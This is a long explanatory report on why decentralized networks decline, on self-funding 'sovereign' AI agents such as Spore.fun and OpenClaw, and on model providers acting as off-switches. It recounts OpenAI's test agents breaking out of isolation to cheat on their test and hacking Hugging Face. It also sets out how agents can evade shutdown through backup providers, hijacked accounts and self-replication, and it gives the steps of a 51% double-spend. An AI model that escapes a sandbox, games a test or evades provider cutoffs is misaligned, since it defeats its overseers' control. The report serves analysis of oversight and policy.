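Namecoin's blockchain is still running. In mid-2026, MiningBoard's *NMC mining pools* showed a new block about every ten minutes, with a reward of 6.25 namecoins worth $0.93 each. Miners of all the blocks in a day would therefore earn a total of only

$$144 \times 6.25 \times \$0.93 \approx \$840$$

That would normally pay for very little computing power, but Namecoin's miners made 497 quintillion guesses per second (497 exahashes per second) at the puzzle they must solve. Namecoin gets this power through *merged mining*, which lets Bitcoin miners submit the same work to both blockchains at almost no extra cost. According to *New kids on the block* (2016), nearly all of Namecoin's computing power came from merged mining.

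Merged mining keeps Namecoin running when its own rewards could not, but it also makes the network depend on people who mine primarily for Bitcoin. Namecoin's developers acknowledge that one Bitcoin pool, F2Pool, used to control a majority of Namecoin's computing power. During that period, F2Pool alone could have blocked every name registration and renewal, so Namecoin scored one on the smallest-number test despite having no owner. The developers trusted F2Pool because it had given them money and other help.

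### ZeroNet without its creator

ZeroNet hosts websites on their visitors' computers. Anyone who opens a site downloads a copy and can pass it on to others, so no hosting company can take the site down. The site becomes unavailable if everyone with a copy goes offline.

ZeroNet's decline is easier to trace in its software than in its user numbers. Navigating the Darkweb's *ZeroNet* dates the latest official release to September 2019. According to a note on the ArchWiki, a site where Linux users document software, the code was last changed in January 2021, the program had known vulnerabilities, and its main developer had suddenly vanished.

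Installed copies of ZeroNet kept running after he left. Many people used it through Tor to hide their location, and when Tor replaced its old type of address with a new one, ZeroNet needed new code to keep working with Tor. Volunteers made zeronet-conservancy, which continued the project and supported the new addresses. Its developers write that it didn't require users to trust one or two people.

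Anyone could release a new version of ZeroNet because its code was public, and several groups did. Most of these versions were later abandoned too, although accounts differ on which are still active. Navigating the Darkweb lists only ZeroNetX as active, while zeronet-conservancy's developers say they are still working to sustain the network. Splitting a small community among several versions leaves fewer people to maintain each one.

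A program that nobody updates can also stop working for new users before it stops working for existing ones. ZeroNet uses BitTorrent trackers, which other people run, to find computers with a copy of a site. If the trackers in an old version close and nobody adds new ones, existing users may still have working peer addresses, but new users may find nobody to connect to.

### Gnutella after LimeWire

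Gnutella had millions of computers, far more than any of these networks. Its steep decline began with the court order against LimeWire in October 2010, so it is only partly an example of a network that faded by itself. But neither the court nor the company could stop the other programs that used the network, so its later decline needs another explanation.

Freedom to Tinker's *The End of Gnutella?* (2011) attributes Gnutella's decline to the loss of LimeWire's spam control. LimeWire's maker had earned money from advertisements and a paid version, but FrostWire, another program that used the network, had neither. Spammers overran the network, some of them to block the sharing of copyrighted music, and FrostWire later left it.

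The author had argued before the ruling that any open file-sharing network without spam control would decline this way. The sequence of events fits that prediction but doesn't show how much spam contributed. Many people had stopped using Gnutella when LimeWire stopped working, and BitTorrent was already a popular alternative. In any case, Gnutella had relied on a company to control spam, which no participant had to do and few could afford to do for free.

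### Ethereum Classic and the price of an attack

A blockchain that shrinks can become dangerous to use while it is still running. On chains that use mining, anyone with more than half of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions, which is called a *51% attack*. It usually goes like this:

1. The attacker deposits coins at an exchange, trades them for another currency and withdraws it.
2. Meanwhile, the attacker secretly mines a different version of the chain, in which the same coins went to an address of their own.
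3. Once this version contains more work than the public one, the attacker publishes it.
4. Other computers switch to it because their software always accepts the version with the most work. The deposit disappears, and the attacker has both the coins and the money from the exchange.

Ethereum Classic, the chain that rejected Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft, was easy to attack because it had little computing power. Soon after the split in 2016, it had about 16 percent as much as Ethereum, according to *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016). Miners earn the chain's own coin, so when its price falls, some leave because they can no longer cover their electricity bills. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) reports that a fall in price had greatly reduced Ethereum Classic's computing power since 2018. In January 2019, an attacker took an estimated $1.1 million from several exchanges.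 By August 2020, the chain's developers put its computing power at about 3 percent of Ethereum's, according to ForkLog.

Machines that mined Ethereum could also mine Ethereum Classic, and their owners rented them out by the hour through a marketplace called NiceHash, so an attacker didn't need to own any equipment. Ethereum Classic was then attacked three times within a month.

| Start of attack or date reported, 2020 | Blocks replaced | Value spent twice |
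|---|---:|---:|
| 31 July | 3,693 | $5.6 million |
| 6 August | 4,236 | about $1.7 million |
| 29 August | over 7,000 | unclear |

Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* traced the first attack by comparing the two versions of the chain. The attacker rented computing power for about $192,000 and spent $5.6 million in coins twice, a return of about 29 to 1. Mining rewards of around 13,000 coins, worth roughly $90,000 at the time, covered almost half the rental cost. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* reported that the same attacker tried to spend about $3.3 million twice in the second attack and succeeded with about half of it.

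After the third attack, The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) put the theoretical cost of renting enough mining power for such an attack at $4,860 an hour. It equated the 7,000 replaced blocks with about two days of mining, but at the second attack's rate of 4,236 blocks in 15 hours, they would have taken about 25 hours.

The developers advised exchanges to wait for well over 7,000 further blocks before accepting a deposit. This made double-spending more expensive, but honest customers had to wait more than a day. On a chain in this position, attacks can make the coin less useful, so its price falls, more miners leave and the next attack costs less.

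Ethereum Classic, by contrast, kept running. The attacks destroyed trust in recent transactions but didn't stop new ones. Some companies have since withdrawn their support, including Bitquery, which no longer lists Ethereum Classic among the blockchains it covers.

Other small chains had the same problem. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) reports 18 attacks on four of the 20 chains that researchers monitored from July 2019 to February 2020. Some of the attacks on Bitcoin Gold appeared to be counterattacks, in which a victim used the same method to reverse a theft. The researchers had chosen chains that looked vulnerable, so four in 20 is probably higher than the proportion among all mined blockchains.

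Namecoin avoids much of this risk through merged mining, because an outsider would have to match the computing power of the large share of Bitcoin miners who also mine Namecoin. However, a sufficiently large Bitcoin pool could attack it without renting any computing power.

### When a network is dead

It is hard to say when a decentralized network has died, because a single computer can preserve an entire blockchain and anyone with a copy can try to restart it years later. The balances and programs would still be there, but with only one miner, the chain would have no protection against anyone with a faster computer. If two people restarted it separately, there might be no community left to decide which version was genuine.

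Restarting may also require changing the network's rules. Bitcoin, for example, adjusts its mining difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks. If 99 percent of the computing power left just after an adjustment, each block would take about 1,000 minutes instead of ten, and the next adjustment would be almost four years away. The remaining participants could agree to lower the difficulty sooner, but someone would have to write the new software and persuade the others to install it.

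A network that depends on its users' files is harder to revive. If nobody kept a copy of a ZeroNet site, restarting the software won't bring it back. New users could run the old OpenBazaar program but would have to rebuild the market. A practical test is whether a newcomer can connect and use the network for its original purpose. Namecoin passes this test, though few people have shown much interest in using it.

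Published counts of "dead" tokens are an unreliable measure of how long decentralized systems last. A website may list a token as dead because nobody has traded it recently, its homepage has disappeared, or its developers have stopped updating the code. These are signs of abandonment, but most tokens are smart contracts on a larger blockchain and will keep working as long as it does. The counts can also miss dead projects, since an owner can fake trades to make a token look active.

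The total number of tokens is also a poor basis for comparison, because tokens cost little to create and many never have any real users. A high proportion of dead tokens therefore shows mainly that most new projects fail to attract users, not that they lose them. For a network that people once used, more informative measures are how many participants are online, how much they do there, when developers last updated the software and what an attack would cost.

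On these measures, all five networks declined or became easier to attack, even though none had an owner who could shut down the whole system. Without such an owner, nobody was obliged to update ZeroNet, find customers for OpenBazaar or keep spam out of Gnutella.

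## Spore.fun and other AI agents built to run without an owner

Unlike OpenBazaar or ZeroNet, an AI agent could in principle keep itself running by earning money, paying for its own computers and changing its methods when they stop working. Since 2024, developers have released several agents meant to do some of this. They mostly use cryptocurrency, because a program can control a crypto wallet without a bank account or a legal identity.

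### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey, appeared on the social network X in June 2024. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that it asked for and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its fans later launched a token called GOAT, whose total value briefly reached $1 billion.

All this depended on one social media account, which X could have suspended at any time, as Hu and Rong point out in *Sovereign Agents*. A suspension wouldn't have emptied the wallet or deleted the program, but it would have cut Truth Terminal off from the followers who gave its tokens their value. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board to guide its development. This would have put the chatbot under more human control.

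Freysa was an experiment in which people tried to persuade an AI agent to release a prize fund. According to Hu and Rong, nobody could overrule the agent's decisions about the money except by persuading it. They call this sovereignty "domain-specific" because it covered only the fund. Sole authority over a fund does not make an agent hard to shut down, because somebody else may be able to switch off the computer it runs on.

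### How Spore.fun worked

Spore.fun was a more ambitious attempt to remove human control. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which provides computing on protected hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in evolution. Each agent ran in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The agent kept its wallet keys there, which was supposed to prevent Phala and the developers from taking its money.

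A new agent issued its own token on the Solana blockchain, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to pay for computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create successors with slightly different settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was meant to transfer any remaining money to a common fund and shut itself down.

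People helped shape new agents, even though one of the project's rules was that only AI could create AI. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that holders of an agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its successors.

### Thirteen successors, none alive by May

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions on Solana and held two one-hour interviews with core developers.

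| Generation | Agents created | Still running on 18 May 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The study doesn't give each agent's lifetime or cause of death, though it describes several pressures on them. None of the 13 successors can have lasted five months, because the experiment hadn't been running that long.

The most direct threat came from *snipers*, traders and automated programs that watched the wallets used to fund new tokens. When an agent launched a successor's token, snipers immediately bought most of the initial supply. According to the study, they wiped out "Generation 1", which presumably means the first attempts to launch successors, since the original agent was the only survivor.

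The developers patched the software to spread each launch across seven candidate tokens and keep the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair to them. A later version launched candidates in several random stages and published a token's address only if early buying looked normal. Hu and Rong acknowledge that these patches were crucial to the later generations, so the agents survived as long as they did partly because people maintained their software.

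The first two successors, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. After about two weeks of separate exchanges on X, Adam posted a message rejecting human involvement in its successors, while Eve's posts welcomed it. Tong then set out rules under which Adam's successors would have no protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept design proposals from people and set money aside for running costs. Neither line survived until May.

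All the agents also relied on speculators buying new tokens, so all were vulnerable when that market slumped. However, their extinction is weak evidence that agents can't survive by themselves, because Spore.fun was designed to end unpopular ones. A developer told Hu, Liu and Rong that the server stopped running an agent if its token's value fell for two weeks. This differs from the published rule about reaching $500,000, but either rule could end an agent that still had money.

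### Why people build agents they can't control

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people experienced with decentralized agents, including developers, founders and an academic, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analyzed eight recorded talks from a 2025 Ethereum conference. They found many of the interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, and warn that the interviewees may therefore have similar views. The study is therefore a good source on why enthusiasts build such agents, but it can't show how common each motive is.

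The developers' main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that buyers trust an agent's token more when the agent holds the keys, because no human can suddenly sell everything. Others wanted to prevent a company from secretly changing an agent that managed other people's money. DeFi developers give much the same reasons for renouncing an admin key.

An AI agent's decisions are much less predictable than a smart contract's. In Spore.fun, hostile users repeated false claims about a token until an agent treated the token as its own. An agent with sole control of its wallet could lose everything in it through this kind of manipulation, and an honest developer could not step in to help, because the safeguard against dishonest developers locks out all developers.

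It is also unclear who would be responsible for the damage. A court can't fine or imprison an agent, and the developer may have given up control of it. One interviewee thought his team remained legally responsible for an agent whose token somebody else had launched, because the team still controlled whether the agent ran.

### Who could have stopped Spore.fun

Hu and colleagues write that the deployer of such an agent can't shut it down once it is on "trustless" infrastructure. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong say that Spore.fun's developers couldn't terminate its agents. But their own field study mentions a "kill switch" that let the developers end any agent at will. The field study is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the developers, and an interviewee in *Trustless Autonomy* also describes adding an off-switch.

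Even without this switch, the agents depended on several outside parties.

| What the agents needed | Who supplied it | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Chip makers | Stop vouching for a chip's security |
| Computing, including the AI model | Phala's network | Stop running the agents |
| An audience | X | Suspend or limit their accounts |
| Income | Token buyers | Stop buying, if enough of them did |

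The chip makers had the least direct control. A TEE can produce a cryptographic proof of what code it is running, and others accept that proof because they trust the manufacturer. If the manufacturer withdrew support, the agent might keep running, but nobody could be confident that its keys were still safe.

The host had much more power, because a TEE protects an agent's secrets from the machine's owner but doesn't stop the owner from turning the machine off. Phala says its TEE servers host the agents' operations. Its network has many machines with different owners, so one owner couldn't necessarily have stopped every agent. But the developers could have, so Spore.fun scored one on the smallest-number test.

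X could also have done serious damage. It limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number to use its developer tools, and in April 2025 banned "inauthentic" accounts. No single token buyer had power over an agent, but buyers could abandon it together, as OpenBazaar's buyers and sellers did.

Several interviewees in *Trustless Autonomy* recognized these dependencies. One said that an agent written entirely as smart contracts would be hard to stop, but that most current agents fail without data feeds or API access. Another said that it is very difficult to prove an agent has stopped for good, which is more defensible than claiming that nobody can stop it. Someone may have kept a copy of the agent's program and memory and could start it again elsewhere.

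### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to escape such dependencies. It defines a *self-sovereign agent* as one that acts without real-time human oversight (operational independence), obtains and spends its own resources (resource autonomy), continues elsewhere if it loses a machine (persistence), and changes its methods when conditions change (adaptive capability). An agent can acquire these properties gradually, so the paper proposes four levels.

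| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks for a sponsor | The sponsor closes its accounts or ends the program |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine |
| 3. Persistent | Replace copies that it loses | Others remove copies faster, or conditions change |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code | In theory, no single party |

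Spore.fun doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its agents earned income and created successors, which resembles level 3, but the successors ran on the same network and had the same off-switch. Qu and colleagues describe existing projects such as Spore.fun and Truth Terminal as economically limited because most rely on a single source of income, usually a token.

The developer of an agent that creates others might also keep a way to shut them down. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can withdraw the money they need. Qu and colleagues expect agents that share a wallet with their developer, or pay the developer part of their surplus, to appear before fully independent agents because they are more profitable for developers.

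### Whether an agent can pay its way

The first of their two conditions is that an agent's expected revenue $R$ must at least cover its operating costs:

$$E[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The costs are, in order, running the AI model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a price of roughly $1 an hour for a model from the company MiniMax. At that price, a week of continuous operation would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. The agent might break even, but it would lose money in a slightly worse week.

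The original Spore.fun agent was much better funded. Its wallet held about $114,000 in May 2025, enough for 13 years at $1 an hour if the agent could have sold its holdings at their stated value. That would be doubtful if they were mostly its own token.

In the 16 March 2026 version of the paper, Qu and colleagues say that agents can earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks, but in the 13 April version they find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods. Both versions cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent successfully completed 2.5 percent of the work.

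Both assessments can be true if the agent earns far more from each success than it spends on each attempt. But few customers would keep hiring a freelancer who failed 39 jobs out of 40. The figure dates from 2025 and probably understates what agents can do now, because AI models have improved considerably since then.

Better models may not solve the whole problem. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of agents running on the open internet, reports that they had "almost no way to actually earn" and that they mostly reacted to others, starting little work themselves. The lack of income may be harder to fix than the passivity, because freelance sites and other platforms often require proof of identity or ban automated accounts.

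Some companies claim to have built AI agents that support themselves. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* promotes Sovra, an AI cartoonist that supposedly "earns for its survival". But according to the same description, human contributors help improve Sovra, and EigenCloud has a commercial interest in the idea. To confirm that an agent supports itself, an outsider would need to check its income and all its costs, including any unpaid human work, over many months.

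### Replacing copies faster than others remove them

The second condition is that new copies of the agent must appear faster than others take them down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Both rates are per copy. Suppose each running copy produces an average of 0.2 new ones a day, while hosts and other parties remove 0.3 a day for every copy running. A population that starts with $N_0$ copies then has

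$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(0.2-0.3)t} = N_0\,e^{-0.1t}$$

after $t$ days, and it halves in

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{0.1} \approx 6.9 \text{ days}$$

A population of 1,000 copies would shrink to about 50 in a month. If the rates were reversed, it would double every week.

This condition works only if removals are independent of each other. Suppose each copy produces 0.05 new ones a day and the average removal rate is 0.01, so the condition holds easily. If hosts find and remove copies one at a time, the population grows by about 4 percent a day. But suppose all the copies use the same model supplier, which never removes individual copies but has a 1 percent chance each day of banning them all. The average removal rate is still 0.01, yet the chance that the agent survives a year is only

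$$0.99^{365} \approx 2.6\%$$

After such a ban, no copies would be left to produce new ones, however fast they had been spreading. But if one decision removed only 90 percent of the copies, the rest could grow back to the original number in about two months at 4 percent a day. An agent's survival therefore depends on both how fast its copies multiply and how many of them one decision can remove. The owners of machines infected with Conficker had to clean them separately, which took years, while one signed update disabled most of Mozi in about a week.

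### Dean Ball's case for identification

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that making them identifiable would be better than banning them all. He was responding to a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face. He calls those agents rogue but not sovereign, because their model never left OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could still have switched it off.

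Ball expects later agents to overcome this limitation. The abilities they would need, such as working for long periods and managing money, also make them useful to businesses, so companies will keep developing these abilities. Making one company's models safer won't control everyone else's. Ball writes that some people have told him they intend to release self-sovereign agents.

He thinks the cost of computing will be the main natural limit on their number. Many agents competing for online work would drive down its price, and some might turn to crime because it pays better. He thinks a complete ban would make this worse by excluding even law-abiding agents from legitimate work, much as drug prohibition worsened drug-related crime.

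Ball would instead give every agent a permanent identifier. An agent working for someone would be traceable to that person, and one without an owner would be registered as such. Businesses could refuse to deal with agents that broke the law, and authorities could freeze those agents' money. He would also bar ownerless agents from some activities in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating construction equipment. People could still post anonymously online. He admits that nobody is close to building such a system. He thinks an effort led by the US government would probably fail, and suggests that a startup or nonprofit might build the system with government as a partner.

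One reader objected that people at AI companies call the danger inevitable while continuing to create it. The criticism of the word "inevitable" is fair. Ball gives good reasons to expect that someone will eventually release a self-sovereign agent, but not that there must be many, and he says their number is highly uncertain. Qu and colleagues argue more carefully that central control affects how common such agents are but can't rule them out. A law that cut their number from a million to a hundred would still be worth having.

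Ball's comparison with drug prohibition also treats two kinds of ban as one. Barring existing agents from legal work might push them toward crime, but punishing people who deliberately release agents could prevent some agents from existing. Anonymous developers might ignore the law, though the well-funded people Ball has met would have more to lose by breaking it.

He considers blacklisting every ownerless agent based on a particular model if enough of them commit crimes, partly to give AI systems that help build new models a reason to make those models behave well. This conflicts with his own argument, because it would shut law-abiding agents out of the legal economy for what others had done, which is his main objection to a ban.

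Another reader pointed out that knowing who is accountable for a decision doesn't show whether the decision was right. Identification would still help victims and investigators, and it is a better starting point than treating every ownerless agent as a criminal. But it would work only if cloud hosts, payment companies and other suppliers turned away agents without an identifier. A ban would rely on many of the same companies, so identification would be no easier than a ban to enforce against an agent that doesn't need them.

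## Model providers as an off-switch for AI agents

The company that runs an AI agent's model can stop the agent by refusing its requests, even if the agent's program is still installed and it still has money in its wallet. This works only if the company can tell which requests to refuse and the agent has no other model it can use.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free agent program that people install on their own machines. It runs continuously, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can browse the web, manage files and send emails. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). OpenClaw doesn't include a model, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or xAI, or to one running on their own hardware.

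On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post. It claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. An image of its homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million agents but about 1.5 million posts. Even if every post had come from a different agent, nearly half of the accounts would never have posted. Registration took a single request without a login, so the number of accounts does not reliably show how many agents were working.

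An OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by installing a set of instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that the instructions make the agent fetch another file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the steps in it. Moltbook's operator therefore has something much like a botnet's command-and-control channel, except that the agents' owners agreed to it. The operator could end all activity on Moltbook by shutting down the server, but the agents would carry on with their other work.

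Nobody has a similar switch for OpenClaw itself. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 installations that outsiders could reach over the internet in late March 2026. That count excludes installations set up privately, as the developers intended. Each owner can turn off their own agent, but the installed copies would keep running if the project's developers stopped work. To stop many copies at once, someone would have to act through something the copies share, such as a model.

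### Which models the agents use

There is no complete count of the models behind these agents. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that an agent's settings are on its owner's machine, where Moltbook can't read them. The models can't be counted from the agents' output either, because OpenClaw acts under its owner's identity and leaves no public trace that would distinguish its work, according to Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*.

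The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. It measures use in *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed the ten models that OpenClaw used most in November 2026. The table groups them by developer.

| Developer | Models in the top ten | Tokens (trillions) | Share of OpenClaw's total |
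|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StepFun | 1 | 6.72 | 48% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.65 | 19% |
| MiniMax | 2 | 1.33 | 9% |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0.90 | 6% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0.30 | 2% |
| All other models | – | 2.1 | 15% |

The shares are accurate only if OpenRouter's total of 14 trillion tokens covers the same month. It almost certainly does, because the top ten alone used 11.9 trillion.

Two companies, StepFun and DeepSeek, developed the models behind two thirds of this traffic. If they refused to serve agents, many would be interrupted, but most could switch to another model, since OpenClaw's users had tried 498 of them on OpenRouter. A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model from other companies that run it.

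No model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google made the top ten in OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, but many OpenClaw agents may still use them. The ranking covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it misses people who buy access directly from a developer or run a model themselves. It also counts tokens instead of agents, so a few very busy agents can outweigh thousands of quiet ones.

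The leading models also change quickly. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that a MiniMax model was the most used on OpenRouter in February 2026, with 2.45 trillion tokens in one week. That figure covers every program on the platform, not just OpenClaw. Still, customers who switch models this readily would probably not stay offline for long if one developer refused to serve them.

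OpenRouter itself is a more serious chokepoint for some of these agents. An agent whose only account is with OpenRouter can use hundreds of models but depends on one supplier, so it scores one on the smallest-number test.

### Anthropic's price change

Until 4 April 2026, Anthropic let people who paid a flat monthly fee for its Claude models connect OpenClaw to their subscription. In an email quoted in InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026), the company told subscribers that such tools would "draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription". Some users' costs rose as much as fiftyfold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Steinberger, who had joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

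Anyone willing to pay for each use could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, so this was closer to a price increase than to the cutoff both headlines describe. The difference would have meant little to many owners, since a fiftyfold increase would have raised a $20 monthly bill to $1,000.

A provider could stop a self-funding agent in the same way by raising the model's price, without refusing it service. In the example based on Qu and colleagues' figures, an agent earned about $200 a week and needed a model that cost $168 a week. If the price had risen by a fifth, the agent would have lost money every week until its savings ran out, unless it found a cheaper model.

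It isn't clear how many OpenClaw users left Claude. The absence of Claude models from OpenRouter's November ranking doesn't show this, because the affected subscribers had been connecting to Anthropic directly and were never in OpenRouter's figures. Chinese models already had 61 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in February, before Anthropic changed its terms.

### What a provider can do, and how agents get around it

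A provider has several ways to stop an agent besides raising its price.

| Provider's action | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke an access key | Every program that uses the key | The operator may have other keys |
| Close an account | All of that customer's keys | The operator may open or steal another account |
| Refuse particular requests | One kind of use | Harmful work can look like ordinary work |
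| Retire a model | Every program that works only with that model | Lawful users lose it too |

These actions work best on a level 1 agent in Qu and colleagues' scheme, because it relies on a sponsor's accounts. An agent that can open and pay for its own accounts is harder to stop. Qu and colleagues point out that OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency, so an agent may not need a bank account to buy access to a model.

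An agent can switch to another provider automatically. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), OpenClaw can choose among providers by performance, cost or availability. An agent with a single provider has to wait out an outage or a ban, but one with a backup may lose only a few seconds, and its owner might not notice.

An agent can also run on a model account that somebody else pays for. More than 15,000 of the exposed OpenClaw installations had known flaws that let outsiders run programs on them, and an intruder on one of these machines could use the owner's model account. If the provider closed that account, the owner would lose access, but the intruder could still look for another account to use.

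Some people run open-weight models on their own servers and leave them exposed to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured exposed servers that use Ollama, a popular program, and found that ten hosting companies accounted for about 47 percent of its observations. Those companies could warn their customers or change the default settings, but more than half of the observations were on other networks.

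Investigators also have to find out which provider to contact, but a company under attack by an agent may see only the agent's messages. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a program identified the type and size of the model behind a conversation 98 percent of the time, and told two very similar models apart with 95 percent accuracy. Recognizing an agent's hidden instructions was harder, and the best method scored 0.768 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1.

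Such a test is useful for a model that only one company runs, since that company could search its records for the account responsible. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because anyone could be running it. A company that runs the model may also have trouble spotting the agent among its customers. A request to write an email or debug a program looks much the same whether it comes from an office worker, an OpenClaw agent or an agent without an owner.

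### Accounts and malware that providers have cut off

Model providers have cut off spies and criminals. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about 30 organizations, and it believed they were working for the Chinese state. Over the next ten days it banned their accounts as it identified them. The hackers could still have moved to another company's model.

Malware that relies on a hosted model is easier to disable, because it can't switch providers unless its author has prepared for that. In 2025 Google's threat researchers described PromptFlux, a program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. But PromptFlux still seemed to be in development, so the case is little evidence of how well the same step would work against a large infection.

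The same year, the security company SentinelOne studied a more serious case, the malware LameHug, which Ukrainian authorities linked to Russian hackers. LameHug got its commands from an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face. SentinelOne found that the malware carried hundreds of access keys, presumably so that it would keep working if it lost some of them. But all the keys were for Hugging Face, so that company could have cut off every copy by itself. The copies would have stayed on the infected computers, as Conficker did, but without a source of new commands.

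### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself, which prompted Dean Ball's essay. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment, and the agents got out to look for ways to cheat on the test. Because their models never left OpenAI's computers, this was about as easy a case as possible for a provider's off-switch.

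OpenAI published a detailed chronology in its technical report on the incident. The table combines that chronology with the findings of METR, an AI evaluation organization that sent investigators to OpenAI's offices.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert about the agents and decide not to stop the test |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face |
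| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has shut down |
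| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

The time from the first theft of data to the first deliberate shutdown was

$$\underbrace{199\text{ h }25\text{ min}}_{\text{until the alert}} + \underbrace{5\text{ h }34\text{ min}}_{\text{until the first tests stopped}} = 204\text{ h }59\text{ min}$$

or about eight and a half days. Some 97 percent of it passed before the alert. A faster way to stop the agents would have saved a few hours at most, while earlier detection could have saved more than a week.

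OpenAI used its off-switch six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. The eleven it ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of time, but it couldn't identify the process. Hugging Face then removed the rest by locking them out of its systems. The tests OpenAI stopped on 19 July had drawn attention because agents in them attacked OpenAI's own network.

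OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI staff found some Hugging Face credentials during their internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of its own data.

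OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams saw agents using unauthorized messages and internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, the on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that it could continue. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July because of an outage, but resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The 27 June decision is especially relevant because the staff had both the evidence and the power to stop the agents two weeks before the break-in.

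Shutting down the model completely took longer than stopping the tests. Staff reported on 23 July that all work with the model's family had ended, but OpenAI took further steps on 25 July to stop training and running it, and found another active version four days later. Even a company that owns every computer a model runs on may not know where all the copies are.

OpenAI is the only source for the last part of this timeline. METR examined events only up to 13 July and didn't check OpenAI's account of how it responded. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

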